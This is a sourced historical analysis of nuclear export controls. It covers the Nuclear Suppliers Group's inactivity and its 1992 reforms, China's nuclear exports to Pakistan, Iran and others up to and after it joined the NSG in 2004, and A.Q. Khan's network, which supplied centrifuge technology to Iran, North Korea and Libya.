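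Most governments promised to cooperate, but they did not always impose controls. The National Security Archive's *Early Phase of Campaign Brought U.S.-Pakistani Relations to Their "Lowest Ebb"* (2011) shows that Sweden worried about how to restrict goods that were not on the trigger list. A West German diplomat called his country's controls "more than adequate", although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use equipment there. The United States joined the effort that November and made about 300 formal protests over the next three years. An American official credited the protests with stopping centrifuge rotors from Switzerland and some of the bellows, or flexible rotor joints, that Pakistan had ordered from France, but a thousand bellows had already been shipped.

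Britain took almost two years from the first order, and three from the Dutch warning, to control a single product. Craig argues that this was because the law was inadequate, the evidence was unclear and officials were afraid of embarrassment, whereas popular histories have blamed incompetence or a Western willingness to let Pakistan have the bomb. His explanation seems mostly right, though money mattered too. The government gave up a £2 million inverter order but pressed ahead with selling India about £1 billion of Jaguar strike aircraft, despite American warnings that the deal would increase Pakistan's desire for a bomb.

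### Why the group stopped meeting

The NSG held its last full meeting of the decade on 20 and 21 September 1977, the month Emerson's first shipment was due to leave. Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union wanted more meetings. France expected further meetings to make little progress and to revive the complaint that suppliers were ganging up on everyone else.

The United States might have overcome French reluctance, but the Carter administration mainly wanted to stop the spread of reprocessing, and France was already backing out of the Pakistani contract, which it dropped in 1978. To address the wider argument, Carter set up the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a study in which suppliers and buyers would look for ways to produce nuclear energy without spreading the means to make weapons. By June 1977 Nye was reporting opposition to another NSG meeting before the study was finished.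 He later told Stewart that the study had in effect kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass". NSG members also wanted to avoid a row before the NPT review conference of 1980.

The study ended in the early 1980s without finding a technical solution, and nobody reconvened the group. In 1981, Britain took its proposal for multilateral controls on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee, which had more members and a basis in the treaty. But the treaty's wording left the committee little room to deal with goods like inverters. Some governments added their own controls on dual-use items during the decade, and coverage varied widely between countries.

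### When did the NSG start to work?

Most histories date the Nuclear Suppliers Group to the mid-1970s, but Stewart argues that it became a working regime only in the 1990s. In his view, the earlier group produced a useful list and some conditions of sale, but it had no common rule on full-scope safeguards or dual-use goods and no regular way to share information about countries making suspicious purchases. The National Security Archive, however, calls the group an important and enduring institution and notes that exporters kept using its published guidelines during the years when it did not meet.

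The disagreement is partly about what counts as a regime, since neither side disputes that the guidelines existed or that the meetings stopped. Stewart's argument is stronger on Pakistan, because the guidelines hardly covered its main method of buying and members had no standing procedure for dealing with such purchases.

Stewart's suggestion that further meetings would probably have made the NSG the main forum for controlling dual-use goods is harder to judge. The group was still meeting when the first inverter order came in, with a full session in April 1977, while Britain was waiting for the Germans to reply, and another that September, soon after the reply came. By his own account, it never seriously discussed dual-use goods. His case is stronger for the second order. Locke's memo of March 1978 mentions a proposed NSG agenda item on "gray area" goods, which members never took up because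 there was no meeting. A meeting might have saved some months, though West Germany was content with its own controls and could still have blocked a common list.

### Iraq and the reforms of 1992

Iraq made purchases for its nuclear programme in much the same way as Pakistan. According to Wood and colleagues, it began a secret centrifuge project in 1987 and had built and tested a modified Urenco design by January 1991 with help from several German engineers. Unlike Pakistan, Iraq belonged to the NPT and had accepted full-scope safeguards. A stricter safeguards condition would not have stopped its purchases, but controls on dual-use goods might have.

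NSG members met in The Hague in March 1991, for the first time in more than thirteen years. Stewart gives the discovery of Iraq's programme as the main cause, but UN inspectors did not start work in Iraq until May, so the March meeting must have been based on what governments already knew or suspected. There was also pressure from the 1990 NPT review conference, where a committee had called for better coordination of exports and for full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the NSG's work on dual-use goods, said that the problem "was not suddenly discovered" because of Iraq, but that the war had produced the support needed for an early agreement.

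France had changed its position too. With the Cold War over, its old reasons for staying outside the NPT mattered less, and staying out made it less credible on disarmament. By March 1991 it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards, and in August 1992 it joined the treaty. The United States and Germany already required such safeguards under their own policies, so the members now gave up fairly little by adopting a common rule.

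In Warsaw in April 1992, the suppliers agreed to require full-scope safeguards, covering a recipient's current and future nuclear activities, for all significant new nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. They could make exceptions for safety and honour existing contracts, but were expected to bring those contracts into line as soon as possible. Canada had asked for much the same rule in 1975.

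A working group drew up the dual-use list in four meetings over nine months. The list had separate guidelines from the trigger list, so members could control industrial goods without having to treat them as equipment designed for nuclear plants. Commercial and military interests complicated the choice of items. The British Ministry of Defence worried that other members might apply the rules to purchases for Britain's nuclear weapons.

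Members also agreed to meet at least once a year and to notify each other when they refused a licence. In 1978 Britain had relied on telegrams to keep Pakistan from taking a refused order elsewhere. The new notices gave every member such warnings routinely. The notices circulated slowly at first, so the group planned a computerised system.

The reforms left enrichment and reprocessing technology under the old promise of "restraint", because members could not agree on anything firmer. Members also argued about compliance with the new rules, as they did in 1994 over Russia's supply of enriched uranium and a power reactor to India. The rules did not bind suppliers outside the group. Khan was by then offering centrifuge technology to other countries, and China, which did not join until 2004, later sold Pakistan ring magnets for its centrifuges.

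## What did China supply before it joined the group in 2004?

China stayed out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) for the group's first 29 years, and it sold to several countries that Western suppliers had turned down. It had tested a bomb in 1964 and saw the NPT as an unequal treaty that let the great powers keep their arsenals. Until it joined that treaty in 1992, no international agreement required it to put safeguards on what it sold. Pakistan, which shared China's hostility towards India, received the most dangerous items. Many of the other sales seem to have been made for money.

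### Exports by buyer

The evidence for these exports is uneven. China admitted some of them, usually after a newspaper found out. American agencies reached conclusions about others but kept most of the intelligence secret, and a few cases rest on a single press report. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* collected most of these cases in 1996. Iran Watch's *China's Dangerous Exports*, a list from an American advocacy group, adds several more without citing evidence.

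| Buyer | Export | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Weapon design | Early 1980s | US intelligence thought it possible in 1983; Khan later described it; China denies it |
| Pakistan | Weapons-grade uranium for two bombs | 1982 | Khan's account, backed by unnamed US officials; China and Pakistan deny it |
| Pakistan | Tritium, which can boost a bomb's yield | 1986 | West German officials, through the press |
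| Pakistan | Chashma-1 power reactor | Contract of December 1991 | Public contract |
| Pakistan | About 5,000 ring magnets | 1994–95 | US government finding |
| Pakistan | Special furnace and diagnostic equipment | 1996 | Leaked CIA report |
| Iran | Isotope separator and small reactor | Contracts of 1989 and 1991 | Chinese admission |
| Iran | Help with a uranium conversion plant | Mid-1990s | Intelligence reports, through the press |
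| Algeria | Research reactor | Agreed in 1983 | Chinese admission |
| Syria | 30-kilowatt reactor | 1991–92 | Chinese confirmation; part of an IAEA aid programme |
| Iraq | Low-enriched uranium; help with centrifuge magnets | Late 1970s; 1989 | Press |
| Argentina, South Africa | Uranium and heavy water without safeguards | By 1981 | US government briefing paper |
| India | At least 130 tons of heavy water | 1980–84 | Iran Watch only |

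The heavy water for India is the strangest entry. If the entry is correct, China was supplying the rival that Pakistan wanted a bomb to deter. The most likely reason is money. In 1982, the US embassy in Beijing thought China was exporting nuclear goods partly to earn foreign currency, according to declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2004).

In April 1991, the *Washington Times* reported that China was building a nuclear reactor in the Algerian Sahara. China's foreign ministry denied the story on 13 April. On 30 April it confirmed a 1983 agreement to supply a small research reactor of 10 to 15 megawatts, and said China had not needed to ask for safeguards because it joined the IAEA only in 1984. Some American analysts thought the reactor might reach 60 megawatts, based on the size of its cooling towers, and they noticed an anti-aircraft missile battery nearby. Algeria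 promised to accept inspection, and the United States did not pursue the matter further. When France complained, China reportedly replied, "We got caught this time in Algeria, but this will not happen again." The National Security Archive notes that this reply is ambiguous.

Iran belonged to the NPT, so China could sell to it openly and lawfully if safeguards applied. In November 1991 China acknowledged selling it a small reactor and a calutron, a machine that separates isotopes with magnets. Iraq had secretly used calutrons to enrich uranium. IAEA inspectors who visited Iran in February 1992 found that this one was set up for zinc and could not enrich uranium at the time. They had arranged the visit in advance and saw only six sites, so they learned little about what Iran might have been doing elsewhere.

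China gave up some larger deals with Iran. American pressure apparently stopped a deal for a 25 to 30 megawatt research reactor in 1992. In September 1995, China's foreign minister reportedly told US Secretary of State Warren Christopher that China would not go ahead with a sale of two power reactors. It is unclear how much American pressure contributed to the second decision, because China and Iran were also arguing about sites, designs and payment.

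### The weapon design

American officials began to suspect in the late 1970s that China was helping Pakistan develop a nuclear bomb, but they had no hard evidence. The CIA's *A Review of the Evidence of Chinese Involvement in Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (1979) called the extent of the cooperation uncertain. By January 1983 the agency had more evidence. Burr (2013), in *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates*, summarises a heavily censored estimate that describes a verbal promise of help in 1974, a conditional one in 1976, and the possibility of "a fairly comprehensive package" of proven design information. In June 1983 the State Department concluded that China had helped with fissile material and "possibly also nuclear weapon design", in a report quoted in Unredacted's *The China-Pakistan Nuclear Connection Revealed* (2009).

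The most detailed account comes from A. Q. Khan. In *Pakistan's Khan confirms China's help with nukes*, Smith and Warrick reported in 2009 on papers he had written while in disgrace. Khan said that in 1982 a Pakistani military transport left the Chinese city of Urumqi with weapons-grade uranium in five steel boxes. The Hindu quotes his figure of 50 kilograms, enough for two bombs. The uranium came with a blueprint for a simple weapon that China had already tested. Khan traced the arrangement to a 1976 deal between Mao Zedong and Prime Minister Bhutto.

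Pakistan also sent technology to China. In Rediff's *China's dirty nuke nexus with Pak revealed*, Khan describes 135 planeloads of equipment sent to central China to help set up a centrifuge plant. China sent back 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride gas, which his laboratory was struggling to make. The equipment he lists includes inverters, which Britain had spent two years trying to keep out of Pakistan. European goods may therefore have leaked twice, first to Pakistan and then to China, though Khan did not say where those inverters came from.

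Khan had reasons to slant his story. He wrote under house arrest and pressure from his government, so it suited him to show that heads of government had approved what he did. China has always denied helping any country get the bomb, and Pakistan's foreign ministry called the report "baseless", according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Denies Report of China Nuclear Ties* (2009). But Khan's account agrees with what American intelligence had concluded separately, and US officials told the reporters they had known of the uranium for decades and had once confronted China in private. The Chinese-language weapon documents that Libya obtained through Khan's network are also physical evidence that China supplied the design. It seems very likely that China supplied the design, and fairly likely that it supplied the uranium.

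The United States never raised the uranium in public. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, it needed Pakistan as a route for arms to the Afghan rebels, and it valued China as a counterweight to Moscow.

### The ring magnets

The best-documented Chinese sale, and one of the smallest, was an order of about 5,000 ring magnets worth about $70,000. The China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation shipped them between December 1994 and mid-1995 to Khan's laboratory at Kahuta, where Pakistan enriched uranium. Kan (2005), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, identifies the seller as a subsidiary of the state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation.

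The magnets were for suspension bearings, which steady the top of a centrifuge's spinning tube. Similar magnets are also used in stereos and windscreen wipers. American officials tacitly accepted that Pakistan could make its own magnets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*.

The *Washington Times* broke the story on 5 February 1996. Its reporter, Bill Gertz, later wrote for the Hoover Institution that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had detected the deal. Two days after the story appeared, Pressler (1996), in *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan*, called on President Clinton to impose sanctions. Larry Pressler, a Republican senator, had opposed relaxing sanctions on Pakistan the year before, and he was annoyed that the magnets had been arriving while the administration lobbied to relax them.

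A 1994 law did seem to require a penalty. The US Export-Import Bank, which lends to foreign buyers of American exports and guarantees their loans, would have had to stop supporting trade with China unless the president issued a waiver. Nearly $10 billion of business was at stake, and Boeing, AT&T and Westinghouse stood to lose the most. In late February, Christopher asked the bank to suspend new financing for a month while he looked for more information.

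The administration was divided over whether Chinese officials had approved the sale. John Deutch, the head of the CIA, reportedly told a White House meeting that officials at some level probably had, and the defense secretary agreed. The Commerce and Treasury departments and the US trade representative, whose job was to promote business with China, said there was no solid proof.

Christopher based his decision on the law, which required sanctions only if China had "willfully" exported the technology. He accepted that a state-owned company had sold the magnets but found no proof that senior officials had known. The White House's *Press Briefing by Mike McCurry* (1996) records the reasons the president's spokesman gave on 10 May. McCurry said the order was so small that central authorities might not have looked at it, Chinese firms had a fair amount of autonomy, the trigger list did not specifically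 name the magnets, and the United States had no information to contradict Beijing's claim of ignorance.

The claim that nobody senior knew is believable for a $14 part, but awkward for China. Six months earlier, a Chinese government paper had said a few designated companies handled nuclear exports and had to apply for approval each time. The seller was China's main nuclear trading company, and the buyer was a well-known enrichment laboratory. If nobody senior knew, either the approval system did not work or it did not treat centrifuge parts as nuclear goods.

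China avoided sanctions by pledging, in a foreign ministry statement on 11 May, that "China will not provide assistance to unsafeguarded nuclear facilities." It neither confirmed nor denied the sale. American officials said China had also agreed to sell no more ring magnets to non-nuclear states, but the public statement did not mention magnets, and the agreement had no means of enforcement. The pledge also did not cover Iran's declared facilities, which were under safeguards. McCurry told reporters that the United States "gave nothing" for the pledge, but it had agreed to forgo sanctions, as American exporters had been asking it to do.

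The U.S. government never ruled on whether the sale broke Article I of the NPT, which bans helping others to build a bomb and had bound China since 1992. Officials told the U.S. Congress (1996) that a finding about the magnets would be legally distinct from a finding that China had violated the treaty.

It is unclear whether China kept its promise. In October 1996 the *Washington Times* reported a CIA finding that the same company had sold Pakistan a special furnace and diagnostic equipment, due to arrive that September. In its report for the second half of 1996, the CIA called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Yet when Clinton certified China's nuclear record to Congress soon afterwards, his administration said it had "no direct evidence" of transfers to unsafeguarded Pakistani facilities since the pledge, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's statement.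 The certification opened the Chinese market to American reactor makers, which gave the administration a reason to judge China's record generously.

The pledge was of some use because Washington could cite it when objecting to sales. In early 1998 American intelligence apparently noticed Chinese firms trying to sell equipment for the Iranian and Pakistani nuclear programmes. Washington passed the information to Beijing, which took steps to stop them. Iran Watch's *China Nuclear Energy Industry Corporation (CNEIC)* (2004) records that American diplomacy blocked the magnet seller's reported offer to supply Iran with hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used to convert uranium into gas.

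### Joining one agreement at a time

China accepted nonproliferation rules gradually, and usually when it wanted something from the countries that had written them. It joined the IAEA in January 1984, while it was seeking American reactor technology. That month its premier, Zhao Ziyang, said in a toast at the White House that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons. The US embassy reported this as a promise that China "will" not do so, but a reader in Washington wrote in the margin that Zhao had said nothing about the future. Chinese officials later confirmed in private that he had meant the future too, but the United States never got that in writing. Congress was unconvinced, and required the president to certify China's good behaviour before the 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement could be carried out. No president did so until 1997.

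China announced in August 1991 that it would join the NPT. Western governments had shunned the country since the Tiananmen killings of 1989, and the Gulf War and the Algerian reactor had drawn attention to its exports. China acceded on 9 March 1992, ten weeks after signing a $500 million contract to build a 300-megawatt power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. Germany and France had declined to make the sale.

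The reactor would be under IAEA safeguards, but Pakistan would not open its other facilities to inspectors. When an American diplomat objected in January 1992, Wu Chengjiang of the Chinese foreign ministry replied that the NPT did not require full-scope safeguards. He was right, and the NSG did not adopt that requirement until April.

In 1995 the United States asked China to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee. The Zangger Committee's rules follow the treaty and so do not require full-scope safeguards. China chose it because of Chashma and joined in October 1997. Because the two groups had different standards, China could join the looser one and keep its customer. Without that option it probably would not have joined either group, since it was unlikely to cancel a $500 million contract with its closest partner in the region.

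China issued its first nuclear export regulations that September and controls on dual-use goods in June 1998. During the talks, Chinese officials said that drafting a dual-use list would take too long. Dick Stratford, an American negotiator, suggested using the NSG's list, which the IAEA had already translated into Chinese. The officials replied that they could not slavishly copy others, but the list China published had the same entries as the NSG's, down to the indentations. Before it joined the NSG, China therefore already controlled nearly everything on the group's lists, but it had not yet accepted the rule on full-scope safeguards.

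### The argument over admission

China applied to join the NSG in January 2004 and promised to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply. On 5 May, a few weeks before the members were due to decide on its application, it signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma. The NSG's rules had always allowed new members to complete contracts they had signed before joining, an exemption known as grandfathering. Chinese officials had been asking how the exemption worked since at least 2002.

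The fullest record of the debate is the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004), a hearing held on 18 May. John Wolf, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, argued that a supplier of China's size should have to follow the same rules as everyone else, and that as a member China would hear complaints from some forty governments instead of one. He said China had cooperated in the Zangger Committee for seven years and had largely stopped its nuclear work with Iran. Wolf admitted that China's enforcement was still poor, particularly for missile and chemical exports, but thought that tying admission to those problems would only end its cooperation on nuclear ones.

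Lucas adds in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that all five nuclear-weapon states could now coordinate their export policies inside one group. This is true, but it assumes that members follow the group's rules, and Nick Smith, a Republican congressman, pointed out that Russia had been a member for years without always doing so. Others on the committee worried that China might use its membership to delay tougher rules, a fair concern because the group decides by consensus. Wolf did not expect trouble. He said that Russia was difficult because it wanted to protect its nuclear trade with India, and that China had no similar interest. His claim was surprising because China had signed a contract to supply Pakistan's Chashma-2 reactor two weeks earlier.

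Tom Lantos, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted the scope of that contract in writing before China joined, because he feared that China would later justify more sales to Pakistan as "follow on contracts". Gary Ackerman asked whether anyone in the American government had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and did not know of anyone who had asked to, although the United States had requested "full information" about the project. He said a company might reasonably refuse to show a commercial contract to a third party. Ackerman replied that this was the time to ask, because China wanted to join.

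The NSG admitted China at its meeting in Sweden later that month. Ackerman had the stronger argument, because asking for the document would have had little downside and Wolf's general case for admission did not depend on leaving the exemption vague.

### More reactors at Chashma, and a waiver for India

Lantos's prediction came true within six years. In March 2010 Mark Hibbs, a nuclear policy analyst, saw two more Chashma reactors on a list of planned projects at an industry exhibition in Beijing. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs, 2011) reports that people present when China joined in 2004 remembered it listing what it still meant to supply and saying that it would sell Pakistan no power reactors beyond the first two. At the NSG's 2010 meeting several governments asked for an explanation. China gave only vague assurances that its exports would follow the guidelines.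 Many took this to mean that China considered the new reactors covered by an older cooperation agreement with Pakistan.

This argument was weak because a general agreement to cooperate, unlike a contract for a particular reactor, could cover any number of reactors, so an exemption based on it would never run out. The evidence against China is also imperfect, since Hibbs relies on the memories of officials at a confidential meeting. If the members had published an agreed list in 2004, there would have been much less to argue about. The State Department objected, but the other members never agreed on a response, and China went ahead. Both reactors were running by the end of 2017.

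The members had also weakened their position by making an exception for India. In 2008 the United States persuaded the NSG to exempt India, whose 1974 test had led to the group's creation, from the full-scope safeguards condition. In return, India promised to put its civilian reactors under safeguards and continue its moratorium on testing. China went along with the waiver but told the group it favoured "non-discrimination", by which it meant similar treatment for Pakistan. By 2010 the United States, Russia and France were preparing to sell reactors to India, and China was preparing to sell them to Pakistan.

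India received its exemption as a buyer, from all the members, after a public argument and in exchange for commitments. China was a supplier that stretched a clause meant for deals already under way, and neither it nor Pakistan gave anything new in return. Pakistan also had a far worse record of passing nuclear technology on. Even so, India's exemption probably did more damage to the rule, because it showed every government that the condition was negotiable for a country with a powerful enough sponsor, which Pakistan also had.

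Hibbs proposed that the group set criteria under which any country without full-scope safeguards could qualify for civilian trade. He expected fierce opposition from governments that regarded the NPT's terms as fixed. Their objection would have had merit, because published criteria would give countries outside the treaty a way to buy reactors without joining it. He argued that China and Pakistan would otherwise go ahead with no conditions, which is roughly what happened.

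This record does not show that admitting China was a mistake. The disputed reactors were under IAEA inspection, which makes them much less dangerous than a weapon design or parts for a secret enrichment plant. But most of the improvement in China's exports came before 2004, through the 1996 pledge and the export laws that followed, so membership explains only part of it. Membership also gave China a veto, and when India applied to join the NSG in 2016, China led the members that refused to agree.

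## How did A.Q. Khan turn from buying to selling?

During the 1980s Pakistan went from buying centrifuge technology to supplying it, as Khan began offering it abroad through many of the same brokers, firms and ports he had used to buy it. He went on to sell to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The main dispute is over how much of this he did for himself and how much for the Pakistani state.

### Surplus parts and unopened crates

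The Kahuta laboratory became Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) in 1981. By Khan's account, it was making enough highly enriched uranium for weapons by early 1983. He started marketing almost immediately afterwards (Pollack, *The Secret Treachery of A.Q. Khan*, 2012). According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), he offered centrifuge technology to Libyan officials in January 1984, but they decided the work was too demanding for their country.

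Khan soon had goods to sell as well as designs. KRL was moving from the P-1 centrifuge to the P-2, which spins about twice as fast, so it had spare P-1 parts. In the mid-1980s he also reportedly began ordering twice as many components as Pakistan needed. Laufer writes that Western intelligence services apparently missed the change because they thought he was working only on Pakistan's own programme.

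Nobody in Pakistan was checking on Khan either. Pervez Musharraf, the general who took power in 1999, writes in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), that Khan received government money without audits and ran his own security, an arrangement he dates to the 1970s. An aide to Musharraf said Khan had "a complete blank check" (quoted in Lin, *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls*). KRL also had the use of cargo planes, and customs officers did not inspect its imports or exports, according to *The A. Q. Khan network*, a Norwegian defence research report (Breivik and Toft, 2007). Pakistan had good reason to give Khan this freedom while he was smuggling parts in, but the same freedom made it just as easy for him to smuggle them out.

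### Who was in the network?

The best-known description of the network comes from Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai who handled much of its shipping. He told Malaysian investigators that it was "a loose network, without a rigid hierarchy", with no head or deputy head (Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police* (2004)). Tahir had an interest in saying this, since Laufer and others call him Khan's chief lieutenant. But Breivik and Toft describe a similar web of friends, relatives and business partners. They add that most members met in one place only once, at Tahir's wedding in Dubai, which Khan paid for.

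The network's technology was much more centralised than its membership. The IAEA concluded that Libya's centrifuge know-how came from one source, while intermediaries arranged for firms in other countries to make the equipment. If a broker retired or died, the others could carry on, but at first none of them could have replaced Khan. He became easier to replace as the network digitised its designs, because anyone with a copy could pass it on.

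Most of the roles in this table are allegations Tahir made to Malaysian police. Prosecutors in several countries later pursued some of them.

| Person | Link to Khan | Alleged part in the exports |
|---|---|---|
| Tahir | Sold air conditioning to KRL from the mid-1980s | Shipped goods through Dubai and handled payments, partly by his own account |
| Heinz Mebus, German engineer | Friend from student days in Berlin | Discussed centrifuge designs with Iran around 1984–85 |
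| Gotthard Lerch, German engineer | Had worked for Leybold-Heraeus, a vacuum-equipment firm that supplied Khan | Shared in Iran's first payment, according to Pollack; sought pipes for Libya |
| Friedrich Tinner, Swiss engineer | Dealings since the 1980s | Prepared valves and found other parts in Europe; his sons helped to equip a workshop in Malaysia |
| Peter Griffin, British trader | Sold equipment to Pakistan for two decades | Planned a machine shop for Libya, which he denies |

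Some of these contacts dated from the early years of the Kahuta plant. Simon Henderson, a journalist writing for the Washington Institute, recalls questioning Griffin about inverters Griffin had tried to buy for the plant in that period. Griffin admits selling Pakistan whatever he legally could but denies any part in the later exports. He won damages from a London newspaper that had reported a guilty verdict against him in Malaysia.

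The allegations against Mebus warrant particular caution because he died in 1992. Musharraf says Pakistani agents intercepted a letter in which Khan advised Iranian friends to name dead people to the IAEA, as he was doing with his own interrogators.

The earnings of most members of Khan's network are hard to determine. According to Pollack, Khan split the few million dollars from the first Iranian deal with his partners. Pakistani investigators later found that he owned several expensive houses and had $8 million in bank accounts. They also suspected him of taking kickbacks on KRL's purchases, so some of this wealth may not have come from exports.

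Khan reportedly told his interrogators that he wanted to strengthen other Muslim countries, but that does not explain why he sold to North Korea. Pollack thinks Khan mainly wanted admiration, and gave money to schools and monuments across Pakistan to win it. This fits his spending fairly well, though he would still have needed money for these gifts.

### What did Iran buy?

Iran turned to the black market after failing to buy what it wanted openly. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007), the most careful account, is based on Iranian documents and interviews with both buyers and sellers. Iranian officials told the agency that Western contracts worth about $10 billion collapsed after the 1979 revolution. They decided in the mid-1980s to look for enrichment technology elsewhere.

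On 28 February 1987 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the prime minister that the activities "should be treated fully confidentially", and the prime minister endorsed the letter five days later. That year an intermediary gave Iran a handwritten, one-page offer. According to *Closure of the Pakistan-Based A. Q. Khan Network Case* (Mishra, 2006), it covered a disassembled sample centrifuge, drawings, plans for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines.

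Iran says it took much less, only drawings, specifications and some components of two disassembled P-1 centrifuges. The IAEA found this consistent with its other information. Iran also received a 15-page document on turning uranium gas into metal and casting it into hemispheres, which is related to making weapon parts. Iran said it had not asked for the document, and the agency saw no sign that it had done such casting. If Iran was telling the truth, the sellers may have included the document to show what else they could supply.

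Iran says that only three researchers worked on the project for the next six years, that they did not ask the network for help, and that the network approached an Iranian company in 1993 with a new offer. The IAEA could not confirm who approached whom, and members of the network gave different accounts.

Tahir described one of the deliveries that followed. In 1994 or 1995, he said, Khan asked him to send two containers of used centrifuges from Pakistan to Iran. Tahir transferred the containers in Dubai to a merchant ship owned by an Iranian company. An Iranian paid about $3 million in United Arab Emirates dirhams, bringing the cash in two briefcases to an apartment that Khan used as a guesthouse.

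The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of the goods offered to Iran in 1993. Libya had made a deal with Khan in 1991, but UN sanctions in 1992 made delivery difficult. The network may therefore have had goods without a buyer, which makes Iran's claim that the sellers approached it somewhat more believable. Between 1994 and 1996, Iran received parts for about 500 P-1 centrifuges and a duplicate set of drawings.

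Many of the parts were poor. To make up for this, the network gave Iran a full set of drawings for the P-2, a better centrifuge, at a meeting in Dubai in 1996, as both sides later confirmed. The sellers could afford to do this because copying the drawings cost them almost nothing. According to some earlier accounts, including Laufer's, Iran also received P-2 parts, but by 2007 the IAEA had no credible evidence of this. Technical meetings between Iran and the network continued until at least 1999.

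The used centrifuge equipment that Khan sold to Iran eventually exposed him. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found traces of enriched uranium on it, some of it highly enriched. Iran had to either admit to undeclared enrichment or explain that the uranium had come with the machines. That October Iran told the agency that the equipment was from Pakistan and showed it drawings that Khan had supplied.

### Centrifuges for North Korea

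The evidence on North Korea is thinner because the country never opened its records, as Libya did, or answered questions, as Iran did. Musharraf says Khan sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, a flow meter and special oils, and arranged coaching that included visits to secret centrifuge plants. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), from the London defence institute RUSI, dates the delivery to around 2000. Breivik and Toft cite an estimate that North Korea ordered parts for 2,000 centrifuges, but it comes from a single unnamed American source.

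North Korea denied for years that it had an enrichment programme. In late 2010 it showed American visitors a plant with about 2,000 centrifuges that resembled the P-2. The visit discredited the earlier denials but did not establish where the machines or their parts came from.

It is less clear whether Pakistan paid for missiles with centrifuges. Pakistan began working with North Korea on missiles in 1992, and KRL based its Ghauri missile on a North Korean design. By 1996 Pakistan was short of foreign currency, which would have made barter attractive. Musharraf insists that Pakistan paid cash. But he had a strong reason to deny a swap, since he writes that American law would have required "disastrous" sanctions if the United States had held the state responsible. Pollack reports that Khan later admitted sending centrifuges as part of the payment. Benazir Bhutto had brought missile blueprints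 back from North Korea in 1993, when she was prime minister. She thought a swap "quite possible" in 1998, after she had left office.

In 2011 the *Washington Post* published a letter to Khan dated 15 July 1998. Its apparent author was Jon Byong Ho, whom Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) describes as North Korea's senior official for missile and nuclear trade. Jon wrote that $3 million had gone to Pakistan's army chief, Jehangir Karamat, and that General Zulfiqar Khan had received $500,000 and three sets of jewellery. He asked Khan to hand over "agreed documents" and components, which would travel on the plane that had brought missile parts to Pakistan.

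Both generals deny the allegations, and Pakistani officials call the letter a fake. Rediff (2011) reported that senior American and other Western officials had confirmed it was authentic. The *Post* said it could not independently verify the details (Fox News), and Henderson, who had supplied the letter, said he lacked the resources to check it (DW's *Nuclear conspiracy*).

In a private letter to his wife in December 2003, Khan had also mentioned a $3 million North Korean bribe to a general. This only weakly corroborates the 1998 letter, because both letters came from him. If the 1998 letter is genuine, it is better evidence of bribery than of a swap agreed between governments. Still, some connection between the two trades seems likely, since the same laboratory was involved in both.

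### Offers to other countries

The best-documented failed offer was to Iraq. In 1990, shortly after Iraq invaded Kuwait, an intermediary told Iraq's security service that Khan could provide an "A.B.", presumably an atomic bomb, in about three years for $150 million. The Iraqis suspected a trap, and the Gulf War interrupted the discussions. IAEA inspectors found records of the offer in 1995. Pakistan denied the story, and investigators never settled whether the offer was genuine.

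Pollack also reports that Lerch's associates approached South Africa in the late 1980s, when it already had a centrifuge programme. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, said he had rejected a written offer from Khan in early 2001.

The network may have had another buyer. The IAEA found records of shipments that did not match anything it recovered, and members of the network spoke of a "fourth customer". Pollack suggests India, because Indian centrifuges resemble Pakistan's, but the resemblance is weak evidence. Olli Heinonen, who led the IAEA's investigation, said he still did not know whom the members meant.

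### Did the Pakistani state approve?

Khan's account of who was responsible changed with his circumstances. On 10 December 2003, as the arrests of his colleagues became public, he wrote to his wife that the generals had "first used us" and were now playing dirty games. But on 4 February 2004 he took full responsibility on television and said that no government official had ever authorised the sales. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and confined him to his house.

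In 2008, after Musharraf's allies lost an election, Khan withdrew the confession. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by Fox News (2015), that the army had supervised the loading of centrifuges onto a North Korean plane in 2000 and had "complete knowledge" of the cargo. He added that Musharraf must have consented. Khan said friends had persuaded him to take the blame in the national interest and promised him freedom in return. He later claimed that a military agency had written the confession for him.

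None of these statements is strong evidence on its own. Khan was trying to protect himself in the letter, was in custody when he confessed, and wanted his freedom when he retracted the confession. Musharraf admits he wanted to avoid a public trial of a national hero, so no court tested the confession.

The Pakistani government's account is that Khan acted alone, for money, and that neither the army nor any past government knew. Musharraf's memoir undermines the claim of ignorance. He writes that in 1999 he received a report that North Korean nuclear experts, posing as missile engineers, were getting secret briefings at KRL. He questioned Khan, who denied it. Later his officials searched a plane bound for North Korea and found nothing, and he learned that someone had warned Khan's people. He removed Khan from KRL in March 2001 but made him an adviser with the rank of minister. This suggests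 that the government knew something about Khan's dealings, though it doesn't show that the government approved of them.

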